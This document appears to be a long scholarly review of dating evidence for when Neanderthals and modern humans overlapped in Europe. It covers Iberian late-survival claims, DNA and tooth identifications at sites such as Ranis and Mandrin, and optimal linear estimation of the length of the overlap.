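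| JA-15 | 0.213 ± 0.099 | 49,400 ± 3,700 |

The first two samples contain no detectable carbon-14, and the third contains a barely detectable amount. Rachel Wood told the Basque science magazine Elhuyar that ultrafiltration gave dates in southern Iberia almost 20,000 years older than the old treatment did, a far larger difference than the team had expected. Contamination with about 2 per cent modern carbon would make a bone of 50,000 radiocarbon years look almost 20,000 years too young.

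Luminescence dating also supports the new dates for Jarama VI. It measures how long ago buried mineral grains were last exposed to sunlight, so carbon contamination can't affect it. Kehl, Burow and colleagues (2013), in *Late Neanderthals at Jarama VI (Central Iberia)?*, used it to date two layers there to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. After re-examining the stone tools, they concluded that the whole sequence was Mousterian, including the top layer, which others had assigned to modern humans.

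The results from Jarama VI and Zafarraya remove two sites from the evidence for late Neanderthal survival. They reveal much less about the other nine, where the team could neither confirm nor replace the old dates. Collagen breaks down faster in warm ground, so the bones that can be dated come mostly from high, cold places. Critics had objected that the last Neanderthals probably lived on the coast, and Wood acknowledged in the interview that the technique could not date their remains there.

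If Neanderthals lived on the warm coast of Málaga or Murcia 38,000 years ago, this study would probably not have detected them, because their food remains would have lost too much collagen. The lack of late dates there is therefore weak evidence that they were absent. The coastal dates from earlier work are not good evidence of late survival either. As Wood pointed out, poorly preserved samples are the most likely to give falsely young dates, so the coastal dates are probably less reliable than the mountain dates that proved wrong.

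Wood left three possibilities open for the centuries after Neanderthals disappeared from the north: Neanderthals still lived in the south, modern humans had already arrived there, or the region was empty. Sediment from that time may also be missing from many caves. Wood and colleagues considered Cueva Antón the only southern site where Neanderthals might have survived late.

### The sites that remain

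Zilhão accepts most of these corrections and adds others. Gruta da Oliveira in Portugal was once a strong case for late survival, because radiocarbon dates on burnt bone and uranium dates on unburnt bone both put its last Mousterian layer at 38,000 to 37,000 years ago. Luminescence dating and new dates on the flowstone above then showed that the whole deposit was tens of thousands of years older. The earlier dates had agreed with each other, but both methods were applied to bone and both gave ages that were far too young.

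The case now rests mainly on the first four sites in the table. The other two are less secure.

| Site | Evidence for a late Mousterian (calendar years ago) | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cueva Antón, Murcia | Charcoal just below the Mousterian layer: 37,400 to 36,200 | Few tools |
| Gruta do Caldeirão, Portugal | Four bones from Mousterian layers: between 42,000 and 35,800 | Dates out of order, and carnivores brought in most of the bones |
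| Cardina/Salto do Boi, Portugal | Sediment just below the last Mousterian: 39,500 ± 1,800 | Large error |
| Foz do Enxarrique, Portugal | Sediment with the tools: 44,000 ± 3,000 and 43,000 ± 4,000; sediment well above: 37,000 ± 2,000 | The tools may be as old as the sediment around them |
| Sima de las Palomas, Murcia | Burnt bone from a layer with Neanderthal remains: 40,100 to 39,600 | Burnt bone may give unreliable dates |
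| Gorham's Cave, Gibraltar | Burnt pine-cone scale: 37,700 to 35,600 | Almost no tools |

Foz do Enxarrique is weak evidence for late survival. Zilhão argues that sediment slid downhill after people had camped on it, so the dates of 44,000 and 43,000 years give only a maximum age for the tools. That is possible, but the dates would fit an ordinary Neanderthal camp of that age just as well. At Cardina, Zilhão suggests that some mineral grains did not get enough sunlight before burial, which would make the sediment look older than it is. Caldeirão is stronger evidence because luminescence dates from the same layers as the radiocarbon dates support a late end to the Mousterian. A model that leaves out the radiocarbon dates for the Mousterian still places its end between 38,900 and 32,200 years ago.

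Cueva Antón, a large rock shelter in Murcia, provides the strongest case for late survival. Its Mousterian tools lie in a layer of rubble above thin beds of silt left by river floods. The laboratory treated four charcoal samples with acid-base oxidation and stepped combustion. Their ages follow the order of the layers, from 32,890 ± 200 radiocarbon years at the bottom to 31,790 ± 270 at the top. Contamination with about 0.5 per cent modern carbon would make 40,000-year-old charcoal look this young, but that much is unlikely to have survived the harshest available treatment in all four samples.

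The dispute at Cueva Antón is therefore about the tools. Wood and colleagues considered the collection too small and undistinctive to identify its makers. Excavators have since published all of it and fitted several flakes back onto their core. The refitted pieces show the Levallois method, in which the toolmaker shapes a core in advance to produce flakes of a planned form. Zilhão regards this method as unknown in unmixed Châtelperronian or Aurignacian collections from western Europe. This is a good answer to the objection that the tools are undistinctive, but the case for Neanderthal makers still depends heavily on one refitted core from one small layer, and Cueva Antón has no Neanderthal bones.

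La Boja, another rock shelter less than two kilometres away, has Aurignacian layers. Zilhão, Anesin and colleagues (2017), in *Precise dating of the Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition in Murcia (Spain)*, use both sites to date the change from Mousterian to Aurignacian. The change must fall between the maximum age of the Mousterian at Cueva Antón and the minimum age of the earliest Aurignacian at La Boja. With IntCal20, this gives the boundary of 37,400 to 37,000 years ago.

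The calculation assumes that the Mousterian ended in the valley before the Aurignacian began, but the dates weakly suggest the reverse. Charcoal from the lowest Aurignacian level at La Boja is 33,170 ± 460 radiocarbon years old, while the charcoal beneath the Mousterian at Cueva Antón is 32,390 ± 280. The difference is only about one and a half times its error, so it may well be chance. Still, the dates do not independently show that one industry followed the other. They would also fit two populations that briefly shared the valley, or a single population of modern humans who sometimes made simple tools.

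The best-stratified caves lack the late Mousterian levels that the Ebro frontier model requires. At La Boja, the first Aurignacian level lies directly on the last Mousterian one, although Zilhão estimates that about seven thousand years separate them. At Cova de Malladetes, near Valencia, 16 centimetres of sediment without any tools lie between the Aurignacian and an older occupation that is probably Mousterian. Zilhão argues that very little sediment built up in caves at the time, while rivers were depositing a lot, so the last Neanderthal camps should turn up beside rivers. This may be right, but he also accepts that people abandoned the area around Malladetes for a time as forest spread. A larger and longer abandonment would explain much of the same evidence without any late Neanderthals.

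### Early modern humans at Bajondillo and Lapa do Picareiro

The Ebro frontier hypothesis would be wrong if modern humans lived south of the river before 38,000 years ago. Archaeologists have claimed that they did at two sites.

In 2019 Miguel Cortés-Sánchez and colleagues reported an Aurignacian layer at Bajondillo, a rock shelter in Torremolinos on the coast of Málaga. They dated it to between 44,800 and 40,600 years ago, at least as early as any in northern Spain. The layer contains only 353 stone pieces, and critics found nothing among them that was clearly Aurignacian. Cortés-Sánchez had also written in 2007 that waterlogged soil sliding downhill might have mixed Mousterian and later tools in this layer. If so, the dated material may belong with the Mousterian tools. He and his colleagues did not explain in 2019 why the earlier interpretation was wrong, so the site is weak evidence for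 an early Aurignacian in southern Iberia.

Lapa do Picareiro, a limestone cave in central Portugal, is a more serious challenge. Haws, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia*, found bladelets there, along with the thick, keel-shaped cores that Aurignacian toolmakers struck them from. Most of the pieces are chert, whereas the Mousterian toolmakers at the cave mainly used quartz and quartzite. The team dated ultrafiltered samples of broken animal bone from around the tools and placed the occupation between 41,100 and 38,100 years ago.

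Zilhão does not dispute that the tools are Aurignacian, but argues that they are younger than the bones. All the distinctive tools came from GG, the uppermost of three levels, yet the earliest dates come from the lowest. The bones may have broken without human help, since animals sheltered and died in caves like this one. The 2020 study also places two bones with younger dates, between 38,800 and 35,600 years ago, about half a metre higher than their published depths imply. At the correct depth they would lie in the same level as the tools, and Zilhão thinks their dates give the tools' true age.

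Haws and colleagues report fresh breaks on the dated bones, no sign of trampling and nearly level sediments, which suggest that little has moved. The early date also does not depend only on the lowest level, because three more bones from GG itself have closely matching radiocarbon ages of 33,790 to 33,910, equivalent to between 39,500 and 37,900 years ago. If the toolmakers broke those bones, modern humans reached Portugal before the supposed frontier disappeared.

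Zilhão prefers the two younger dates partly because they fit the pattern at other southern sites, but Picareiro is supposed to be a test of that pattern. He also treats the possibility that carnivores collected the bones as a serious problem at Picareiro while accepting dates on carnivore-collected bones at Caldeirão, although the luminescence dates do support his case at Caldeirão. Neither side has dated an object that a person unmistakably made, such as a bone point. Doing so would avoid the question of whether the bones and tools belong together.

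Picareiro also weakens the case for Neanderthals at sites with few distinctive tools. A higher level there, FF, contains only simple quartz and quartzite flakes and dates to between 38,600 and 36,400 years ago. Haws and colleagues note that archaeologists in Iberia often attribute such flakes to the Mousterian, although modern humans may have made them. The Levallois core from Cueva Antón is important because it is more distinctive than these flakes.

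### Simulating the two populations

Because there are so few reliable dates, Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025) at the University of Cologne used simulations to try to work out which histories were demographically possible. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* models how Neanderthals and modern humans moved, reproduced and died across Iberia between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago.

The model divides the land into squares 20 kilometres across and scores how suitable each one was for each population. It derives the scores from a climate simulation and the locations of known sites, 99 for Neanderthals and 66 for modern humans in and around Iberia. People tend to move towards squares with better conditions, but there is some randomness in their movement. Populations grow towards the number the land can support, but they shrink if people are so thinly spread that they struggle to find mates. The researchers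 ran three Neanderthal scenarios 1,000 times each, varying the settings by 10 per cent.

| Scenario | Most people per 100 km² | Yearly growth rate | Neanderthals in Iberia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 3 | 5% | Roughly 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2% | 500 to 1,500 |
| Low | 1 | 1% | About 100, in scattered coastal refuges |

In the high and moderate scenarios, severe cold periods reduced the population but did not wipe it out. In the low scenario it died out in 10 per cent of runs and fell below 50 people in 60 per cent, mostly during an early cold period before modern humans arrived. Populations that survived that period generally survived the next one too. The high scenario matched the distribution of Mousterian sites best, but Shao and colleagues rejected it because such a healthy population should not have disappeared. They concluded that the real population was probably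 between the moderate and low scenarios. Because they used the extinction to choose the settings, the model is not independent evidence of why the Neanderthals died out.

To study contact, the researchers added modern humans, who started on the Mediterranean coast of France 43,000 years ago and spread into northern Spain. The University of Cologne's *Study models the transition from Neanderthals to modern humans in Europe* says that the populations did not meet in most runs, but gives no figure. The researchers set the chance of interbreeding at 1 per cent in the paper, though the Cologne article presents this figure as the probability of mixing as an outcome. With that setting, people of mixed ancestry made up about 6 per cent of the total population in the moderate scenario and less than 2 per cent in the low one. No evidence from Iberia shows whether such people existed.

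The simulation does not favour a last refuge in the south, since its surviving Neanderthals are scattered along the northern, western and Mediterranean coasts as well as the southern tip. It also ends at 38,000 years ago, before the Mousterian at Cueva Antón, so it cannot test the best evidence for the Ebro frontier. Its results make a small remnant at Gibraltar more demographically plausible than *Pego do Diabo* argues, because about 100 Neanderthals lasted for thousands of years in most low-scenario runs. But those Neanderthals had refuges on several coasts and no modern humans around them.

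A model like this is most useful for testing whether a claim is feasible and deciding where to look for evidence. The researchers left Cardina out of the data used to score the land, and the high and moderate scenarios still placed Neanderthals there. The model also suggests that modern humans could have travelled inland from northern Spain along the Duero valley, which would explain how a few reached Picareiro so early. When the researchers included Picareiro in the site data, the simulated modern humans arrived on the Portuguese coast about 40,000 years ago. This shows that the journey was possible but does not confirm the date, because adding the site made the surrounding land more attractive to them.

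### Byzovaya

The other claim of late survival comes from Byzovaya, on the Pechora river in northern Russia, close to the Arctic Circle. In 2011 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues dated the site to between 34,000 and 31,000 years ago and described its stone tools as resembling the Mousterian. They suggested that some of the last Neanderthals might have made them. Nicolas Zwyns and colleagues replied in 2012 that the tools were not distinctively Mousterian and could equally belong to a modern human industry.

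Dating is less of a problem at Byzovaya than in southern Spain, because cold ground preserves collagen well and luminescence dates on the sand agree with radiocarbon dates on the bones. But the site has no human remains. Modern humans were living across much of northern Eurasia by then, so stone tools that resemble Neanderthal ones are weak evidence for a Neanderthal population thousands of years younger than any confirmed by fossils.

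## When modern humans arrived and who made the tools

The length of the overlap depends on when modern humans arrived as well as when Neanderthals disappeared. Proposed dates for the first arrival range from about 54,000 to 42,000 years ago, a much wider spread than the uncertainty in the date of the Neanderthal disappearance. More precise dating would not narrow the range much, because the disagreement is mostly about which bones, teeth and tools came from modern humans, and whether a short visit counts as an arrival.

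| Site or industry | Age (calendar years ago) | Evidence for modern humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grotte Mandrin, France | 56,800 to 51,700 | Shape of one milk tooth |
| Ranis, Germany | 47,500 to 43,260 | Mitochondrial and nuclear DNA |
| Bacho Kiro, Bulgaria | 45,930 to 42,580 | Mitochondrial and nuclear DNA |
| Grotta del Cavallo, Italy | 45,000 to 43,000 | Shape of two milk teeth |
| Protoaurignacian, southern Europe | From about 42,000 | Two milk teeth, one with mitochondrial DNA |

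### Telling a modern human from a Neanderthal

Most human remains from this period are single teeth or scraps of bone. Researchers identify a tooth by scanning it and comparing its shape with those of known Neanderthal and modern human teeth. They often use the surface where the enamel meets the dentine, because chewing wears away the crown above it.

Neanderthals and modern humans overlap in many features, so some teeth remain ambiguous. Seghi, Sorrentino and colleagues (2024), in *Morphological and morphometric study of the hominin dental casts*, examined plaster casts of seven milk teeth from Uluzzo C, a cave close to Cavallo. One molar's outline fell within the modern human range, and the other molars' outlines fell within the Neanderthal range. The original teeth are lost, and nobody knows which layer they came from. Larger bones can also be misidentified. A lower jaw from Riparo Mezzena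 in northern Italy was thought to be Neanderthal until *Direct radiocarbon dating and genetic analyses on the purported Neanderthal mandible* showed that it belonged to a modern human.

Proteins can identify a splinter of bone as human, but so far they can't distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals, as DNA can. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to child, so it records a single line of descent, while nuclear DNA comes from all of a person's ancestors.

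### Grotte Mandrin

Grotte Mandrin is a rock shelter above the Rhône in southern France. *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France* (Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues, 2022) describes nine teeth and tooth fragments from at least seven people. The team attributed the teeth in layers C, D, F and G to Neanderthals. Layer E, between D and F, contained a single upper milk molar. The tips of its dentine were missing, so the team reconstructed them in three ways, one of which assumed that the tooth was Neanderthal. All three reconstructions grouped with ice-age modern humans. An analysis of the back part of the tooth, which needed no reconstruction, gave the same result.

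The team could not check this with DNA. It first tested six horse teeth from the site, and their DNA was so poorly preserved that the team decided not to drill the human teeth.

Radiocarbon could not date layer E either, because every new sample from it and the layers below gave only a minimum age. The range of 56,800 to 51,700 years ago therefore comes mainly from luminescence dates and the order of the layers. An earlier sample from layer E gave an age of 33,300 ± 230 radiocarbon years, but if the layer is older than 49,900, that sample contained at least 1.4 per cent modern carbon.

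The stone tools provide some independent support. Layer E contains the Neronian industry, whose small, standardised points, some only a centimetre long, look nothing like the Mousterian tools above and below. Slimak and colleagues compare them with points from Ksar Akil in Lebanon, where similar tools were found with modern human remains. They found no statistically significant difference in the proportions of the tips, though this does not show that the points are the same. The Lebanese layers have younger dates than Mandrin, which counts against the industry having spread from Lebanon. The team suspects that the order reflects the difficulty of dating anything older than 50,000 years.

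Bachellerie, Gravina and colleagues (2025) report in *Châtelperronian cultural diversity at its western limits* that other researchers have questioned whether the tooth belongs with the Neronian tools. The distinctive tools make the claim stronger than the tooth alone would, but it needs DNA or a second fossil before anyone uses it to date the start of the overlap.

### Ranis

In the 1930s, excavators at Ilsenhöhle, a cave at Ranis in central Germany, found leaf-shaped stone points near the base of its eight metres of deposit. The points belong to the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician (LRJ), an industry of central and north-western Europe that some archaeologists attributed to Neanderthals and others to modern humans.

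Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues reopened the cave in 2016 to find out who made the tools found there, and reported their results in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago* (2024). They removed a fallen rock 1.7 metres thick and dug into deposits the earlier excavators had not reached. They then used proteins to screen 1,322 unidentified pieces of bone from both excavations and found eight that were human. They recognised five more by shape. They tested mitochondrial DNA from eleven of the thirteen pieces, and all eleven came from modern humans.

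The human bones from the new excavation lay in two layers. A Bayesian model dates one to 47,500–45,770 years ago and the other to 46,820–43,260 years ago. The collagen was very well preserved, averaging 11.8 per cent of the bone's weight, and only one of the 28 radiocarbon dates in the model was an outlier.

The connection between these people and the LRJ is less direct. The new excavation found no leaf points, only a few less distinctive pieces, including two broken blades of the kind used to make LRJ points. Attributing the LRJ to these people therefore depends on matching the new layers to the layer that produced the points in the 1930s. Similar radiocarbon dates and the same imported Baltic flint support the match.

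Nuclear DNA provided the best evidence linking the deposits from the 1930s excavation to those from the new one. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, identified six individuals among the bones, including a mother and her young daughter. Four fragments belonged to another female, three of them from the 1930s excavation and one from the new one.

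Those pieces were also scattered over a large area, and large carnivores brought most of the animal bones into the cave, so the human bones and stone tools could have reached the layers separately. However, the 1930s records show that excavators found most of the human remains within a day of finding LRJ tools in the same squares, and no Neanderthal remains have been found in these layers. Modern humans are therefore by far the most likely makers of the LRJ tools at Ranis.

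This conclusion is harder to extend to every LRJ site. The industry may reach Britain, where the human jaw from Kent's Cavern probably belongs with it, but the jaw's date is still disputed. Most other attributions rely on tools alone.

Sümer and colleagues also used DNA to date a modern human skull from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, which had given unreliable radiocarbon dates and had no associated stone industry. The skull belonged to a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the Ranis individuals, roughly as close as a second cousin. They must have lived within a few generations of each other, so the skull is also about 45,000 years old.

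### Bacho Kiro

The modern humans from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria were associated with an Initial Upper Palaeolithic industry, one of several early blade industries found from the Near East to Siberia. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* (2021) reports nuclear DNA from three people who lived there between 45,930 and 42,580 years ago. All three had Neanderthal ancestors a few generations back. Their closest later relatives were in East Asia and the Americas, not Europe.

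Researchers can identify these people as modern humans however finely they divide the layer's chronology. Even if people used the cave several times, as Talamo and colleagues suggest, the oldest dated bones show that modern humans had reached the Balkans by about 45,000 years ago.

### The objection that these bones are not diagnostic

Zilhão, d'Errico and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Paradigm Shift for the Middle-to-Upper Palaeolithic Transition*, reject the usual interpretation of Ranis and Bacho Kiro. They describe the human remains as "morphologically undiagnostic", meaning their shape does not show which population they came from. They also argue that ancestry and skeletal shape do not correspond, and that disturbance may have mixed bones and tools of different ages. In their view, Neanderthals and modern humans merged during some ten thousand years of growing contact, so archaeologists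 should not assign each industry to a single population.

Nuclear DNA can distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals without relying on the shape of the bones. The genomes from Ranis, Zlatý kůň and Bacho Kiro all belong to branches of the population that spread out of Africa. Evidence that does not depend on the family tree comes from how often a person inherited different versions of the DNA from each parent. Neanderthals did so at about 2 in every 10,000 positions. The figure is 7 or 8 in the two best-preserved genomes, from Ranis and Zlatý kůň, which is normal for modern humans outside Africa. These people were modern humans with some Neanderthal ancestry, as most people have today.

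Zilhão and colleagues also argue that the people of both industries had Neanderthal ancestors who lived many centuries after the industries began. If so, the people whose DNA was recovered may not represent the first makers. This is possible at Ranis, where the estimated date of interbreeding overlaps the start of the LRJ, but the dates are too imprecise to establish which came first. Even if the industries came first, their first makers were not necessarily Neanderthals, because they could have been modern humans who had not yet interbred.

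The strongest remaining part of the objection is about who made the tools. DNA can show what kind of human a bone came from, but not which tools that person made. Zilhão and colleagues note that Spy cave in Belgium also has LRJ tools, and that its human remains are Neanderthal. The cave's nineteenth-century excavations make it hard to link those Neanderthals to particular tools, but Spy is still a good reason not to attribute every LRJ point in Europe to modern humans.

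The DNA gives mixed support to the idea of a gradual merger. The people of Bacho Kiro had recent Neanderthal ancestors, which fits the idea well. Sümer and colleagues found no recent Neanderthal ancestors at Ranis or Zlatý kůň, where all the Neanderthal DNA came from an episode of interbreeding shared with every other known non-African population.

### The Uluzzian and the Cavallo teeth

The evidence for who made the Uluzzian tools is still not as good as that from Ranis. The Uluzzian was reassigned to modern humans on the basis of *Early dispersal of modern humans in Europe and implications for Neanderthal behaviour* (2011). Stefano Benazzi and colleagues scanned the two milk molars from Grotta del Cavallo and compared their shapes by two independent methods, both of which indicated modern humans. They dated shell beads from the Uluzzian layers, not the teeth themselves, and used a model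 to estimate that the teeth were 45,000 to 43,000 years old.

Zilhão, Banks and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity*, argue that the teeth may not belong to the Uluzzian. A large pit cut through the deposit and into the Mousterian below, and they believe the excavator did not recognise it until 1964. Among the tools assigned to the Uluzzian layers, they found at least eight small bladelets typical of the Protoaurignacian or Aurignacian. Two came from the lowest Uluzzian level, which also produced the teeth. A shell from the top of the Uluzzian was only 19,685 ± 75 radiocarbon years old.

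They were also worried by the codes inked on the stones. Each code should refer to one small unit of the excavation, but some appear on tools from levels at least 60 centimetres apart. They concluded that the excavator had later moved finds to the layers where he thought they belonged.

Moroni, Ronchitelli and colleagues (2018), in *Grotta del Cavallo (Apulia – Southern Italy)*, defend the original association between the teeth and the Uluzzian. Field notes of 15 July 1964, which Moroni (2018) cites in the paper's supplement, place one tooth in the earliest Uluzzian hearth, directly on the last Mousterian layer. The other tooth was 15 to 20 centimetres higher. Moroni and colleagues also found nothing in the early Uluzzian tools that derived from the local Mousterian, which would make sense if newcomers had brought the industry.

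The field notes are the best evidence for the association, because a hearth on the Mousterian surface would be hard to confuse with the fill of a pit. But two other modern human milk teeth, of unknown age, were found in the disturbed fill in 1966, so the fill did contain stray teeth of the kind Zilhão and colleagues have in mind.

Volcanic ash below the Uluzzian layers dates to about 45,500 years ago, and ash above them dates to about 39,850 years ago. These dates confirm the general age of the layers, but they can't show that the teeth were in their original position.

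The 2015 paper preferred Neanderthal makers partly because the oldest diagnostic modern human fossil then known in Europe was the Oase jaw from Romania, which is less than 41,400 years old. DNA has since identified modern humans in Germany and Bulgaria thousands of years earlier, which greatly weakens that argument but does not show who was living in southern Italy. *From Neandertals to modern humans* treats the identity of the Uluzzian's makers as unsettled until researchers find DNA or more human remains. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, a 2026 review, describes the Uluzzian's small backed crescents as resembling African tools, but still calls the link with modern humans somewhat controversial.

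Modern humans probably made the Uluzzian tools. The Oxford project's 2014 estimate relied on these tools to date the start of the overlap with Neanderthals in Europe, but that is no longer necessary. Evidence from Ranis and Bacho Kiro puts the start at least as early, and it is much more securely identified as modern human.

### The Châtelperronian

The traditional case that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian comes from two French sites, Saint-Césaire and the Grotte du Renne at Arcy-sur-Cure. At Saint-Césaire, excavators found part of a Neanderthal skeleton in 1979 in what they took to be a Châtelperronian layer. Later analysis of the tools showed that most were Mousterian, with a few Châtelperronian ones mixed in, and that neither group could be reliably linked to the skeleton.

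Bachellerie and colleagues found the same mixture when they excavated about three square metres of the corresponding deposit. Of the tools they could assign to an industry, 246 were Mousterian and 37 Châtelperronian. The deposit had formed on an open slope after the shelter's roof collapsed, and it contained sediment and stones from higher up.

They also found 96 pieces of pigment and at least 30 pierced periwinkle shells, the first shell beads associated with the Châtelperronian. The shells and pigments clustered with the Châtelperronian tools and not with the Mousterian ones, so the association is probably real despite the mixing. Similar beads are unknown from Mousterian sites but occur at sites of about the same age around the Mediterranean and in south-eastern Europe. Bachellerie and colleagues suggest that the makers were either modern humans or influenced by them. The beads aren't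 enough to establish which, because Neanderthals could have copied or exchanged them.

The radiocarbon date of the Saint-Césaire Neanderthal comes from the skeleton itself, so the doubts about the layer do not affect it. A Neanderthal died there at about the time the industry was ending, regardless of which tools that person used.

At the Grotte du Renne, excavators found Neanderthal remains in Châtelperronian layers that Villa and Roebroeks date to about 44,000 to 41,000 years ago. Bachellerie and colleagues note that the lowest of these layers also contained modern human remains, and that archaeologists disagree about whether the layers are intact. Both populations may have had some connection with the Châtelperronian tools if the layers are intact, but if they are mixed, neither set of remains is evidence of who made the tools.

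The makers of the Châtelperronian therefore remain uncertain. *Stone tools in shifting sands* describes debate about its makers and origin as "ever-present". Neanderthals may have made it, but the best-known evidence no longer supports this, and so far no fossil firmly ties it to modern humans instead.

### Brief arrivals and lasting settlement

Some of the earliest modern humans in Europe seem to have left no descendants. Sümer and colleagues estimate that the Ranis and Zlatý kůň people belonged to a population of around 300 (95 per cent range 242 to 374), a figure that mostly reflects the 50 generations before they lived. Sümer and colleagues found no trace of this population's ancestry in later people. Another study had reported such a trace in two people from Crimea who lived 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but they could not reproduce that finding with better genomes.

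The visits to Ranis were short and infrequent, and at its coldest the area was 7 to 15 °C colder than today. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* notes that archaeologists increasingly see the Initial Upper Palaeolithic as a first migration that may have failed. The word "failed" needs qualifying because the Bacho Kiro people had relatives among later populations in Asia, even if their own group disappeared from Europe.

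Mandrin is the clearest case of a brief modern human stay, if the tooth is modern human. *The three waves* reports five levels with Mousterian tools and Neanderthal teeth above the Neronian, so Neanderthals returned and stayed for thousands of years. It also puts the newcomers' arrival no more than a year after the previous Neanderthal occupation. The genetic evidence suggests these newcomers left no known descendants either, because the ancestors of all non-Africans with sequenced DNA were still a single population several thousand years later.

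Counting from Mandrin would stretch the continental overlap to as much as 14,000 years, but modern humans may have been absent for much of that time. At least 4,200 years separate the youngest likely age of Mandrin's Neronian layer from the oldest likely age of the lower human layer at Ranis, and no modern humans have been securely identified in Europe between them. Counting from Ranis or Bacho Kiro, about 47,000 to 45,000 years ago, starts the overlap at the earliest presence confirmed by DNA, but modern humans may not have lived in Europe continuously after that either.

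Accounts of lasting settlement usually start with the Protoaurignacian, which the Aurignacian followed across much of the continent. Archaeologists attributed the Protoaurignacian to modern humans before they had good fossil evidence. As of 2010, no securely dated human remains were known from the industry (*Testing the Hypothesis of Fire Use for Ecosystem Management*). That changed with a study of the milk incisors from Riparo Bombrini and Fumane, covered in Dental Tribune's *Prehistoric teeth connect modern humans with Neanderthal demise* (2015). The Fumane tooth is the stronger evidence, because its mitochondrial DNA is modern human and resembles that of one of the Ranis individuals.

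Zilhão and colleagues still question where these fossils lay and which population they belonged to. They date the start of the Protoaurignacian to no earlier than about 41,500 years ago, while Slimak and colleagues place its start at Mandrin between 44,000 and 41,550 years ago. A start near the younger end of that range would mean lasting settlement began only one or two thousand years before the last Neanderthals disappeared.

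## Length of the overlap, region by region

Regional estimates range from an overlap of nearly 3,000 years in France and northern Spain to a gap of about 4,600 years in Cantabria. Two opposing errors affect these estimates. Archaeologists have almost certainly never found the first modern human to enter a region or the last Neanderthal to live there, so comparing the oldest and youngest finds makes an overlap look shorter than it was. Measurement error spreads dates out, which can make an overlap look longer or create one between populations that never met.

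### Extrapolating from the last few dates

Palaeontologists call the problem of missing first and last members the Signor–Lipps effect. A Bayesian uniform phase model allows for it by assuming that events happened at a steady rate and then stopped. Optimal linear estimation (OLE), which conservation scientists developed to estimate when species died out, makes a weaker assumption and uses the spacing of the last few dates to estimate how abruptly the record ended. If the gaps between finds stay about the same size, the true end probably came soon after the last find, but widening gaps suggest that the population was probably dwindling and may have lasted much longer.

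Let T₁ be the most recent date, T₂ the next most recent, and so on back to T_k. The estimated end is a weighted sum of these dates:

end = a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + a_kT_k

The weights add up to 1 and depend on a number, ν, which describes the spacing:

ν = [1/(k − 1)] × Σ ln[(T₁ − T_k)/(T₁ − Tᵢ₊₁)], summed from i = 1 to k − 2

A smaller ν means that the dates thin out more gradually towards the end. The weights are then:

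a = Λ⁻¹e / (eᵀΛ⁻¹e)

Here e is a column of k ones, and Λ is a symmetric k × k matrix whose entries, for j ≤ i, are:

λᵢⱼ = Γ(2ν + i) Γ(ν + j) / [Γ(ν + i) Γ(j)]

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions. The matrix describes how far each date is likely to lie from the true end and how those distances vary together. The formula picks the weights that make the expected squared error as small as possible. When ν is 1, which corresponds to a steady rate and a sudden stop, every date except the first and last drops out:

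end = T₁ + (T₁ − T_k)/k

Ten dates spread over 1,000 years would then put the end 100 years after the latest one.

The method also gives an upper limit, a date that the population has only a 5 per cent chance of having survived past. This limit is later than the latest date in the set by c/(1 − c) times the span of the dates, where c = (3.0/k)^ν. The table applies the formulas to two invented sets of ten dates, each spanning 900 years.

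| Gaps between dates | Estimated end | 5 per cent limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years throughout | 150 years after the latest date | 580 years after |
| Widening from 20 to 180 years | 330 years after | 1,230 years after |

To estimate when something began, researchers run the same calculation backwards from the oldest dates.

Optimal linear estimation (OLE) assumes that the last few dates follow a pattern called the Weibull form. The latest values in many kinds of data roughly follow this pattern if there is a definite end, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. OLE also assumes that each date represents a separate occurrence and that the dates are correct. Correctness is the hardest assumption to satisfy for dates around 40,000 years ago, because their errors can be larger than the gaps between them. The spacing of the dates may then reflect laboratory error more than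 population decline.

### France and northern Spain

In *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens*, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) were the first to use OLE to measure an overlap between Palaeolithic industries. They assembled 66 radiocarbon dates from 18 sites: 28 for the Châtelperronian, 28 for the Protoaurignacian and 10 for Neanderthal remains. All were measured since 2000 on ultrafiltered collagen or hydroxyproline, and the team recalibrated them with IntCal20. Six of the ten Neanderthals come from Belgium, because France has only four with suitable dates.

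Optimal linear estimation (OLE) uses only the oldest dates in a series to estimate its start, or only the youngest to estimate its end. Djakovic and colleagues used the nine oldest Protoaurignacian dates, the eight youngest Châtelperronian dates and all ten Neanderthal dates. They took no more than one date from each layer, since several dates from a layer may come from the same visit. They also left out the oldest Protoaurignacian date from Isturitz, in the French Basque Country, because the sample had little collagen and its burial history was unclear.

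They ran each calculation in two ways. In one, they used the average of each calibrated range. In the other, they picked a random age from each range and fitted the model, repeated this 10,000 times, and averaged the results.

| Event | Estimates from the two versions (years ago) | 5 per cent limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protoaurignacian begins | 42,653 and 42,269 | 44,172 and 43,394 |
| Neanderthals disappear | 40,870 and 40,457 | 39,688 and 38,752 |
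| Châtelperronian ends | 39,894 and 39,798 | 37,838 and 37,572 |

Subtracting the Neanderthal end dates from the Protoaurignacian start dates gives an overlap of 1,399 to 2,196 years. Using the end of the Châtelperronian instead gives 2,375 to 2,855 years. The published range of 1,400 to 2,900 years combines these results, so it covers two definitions of the Neanderthals' end and two ways of handling the dates, rather than the usual margin of error. The 5 per cent limits show that the statistical uncertainty is much larger.

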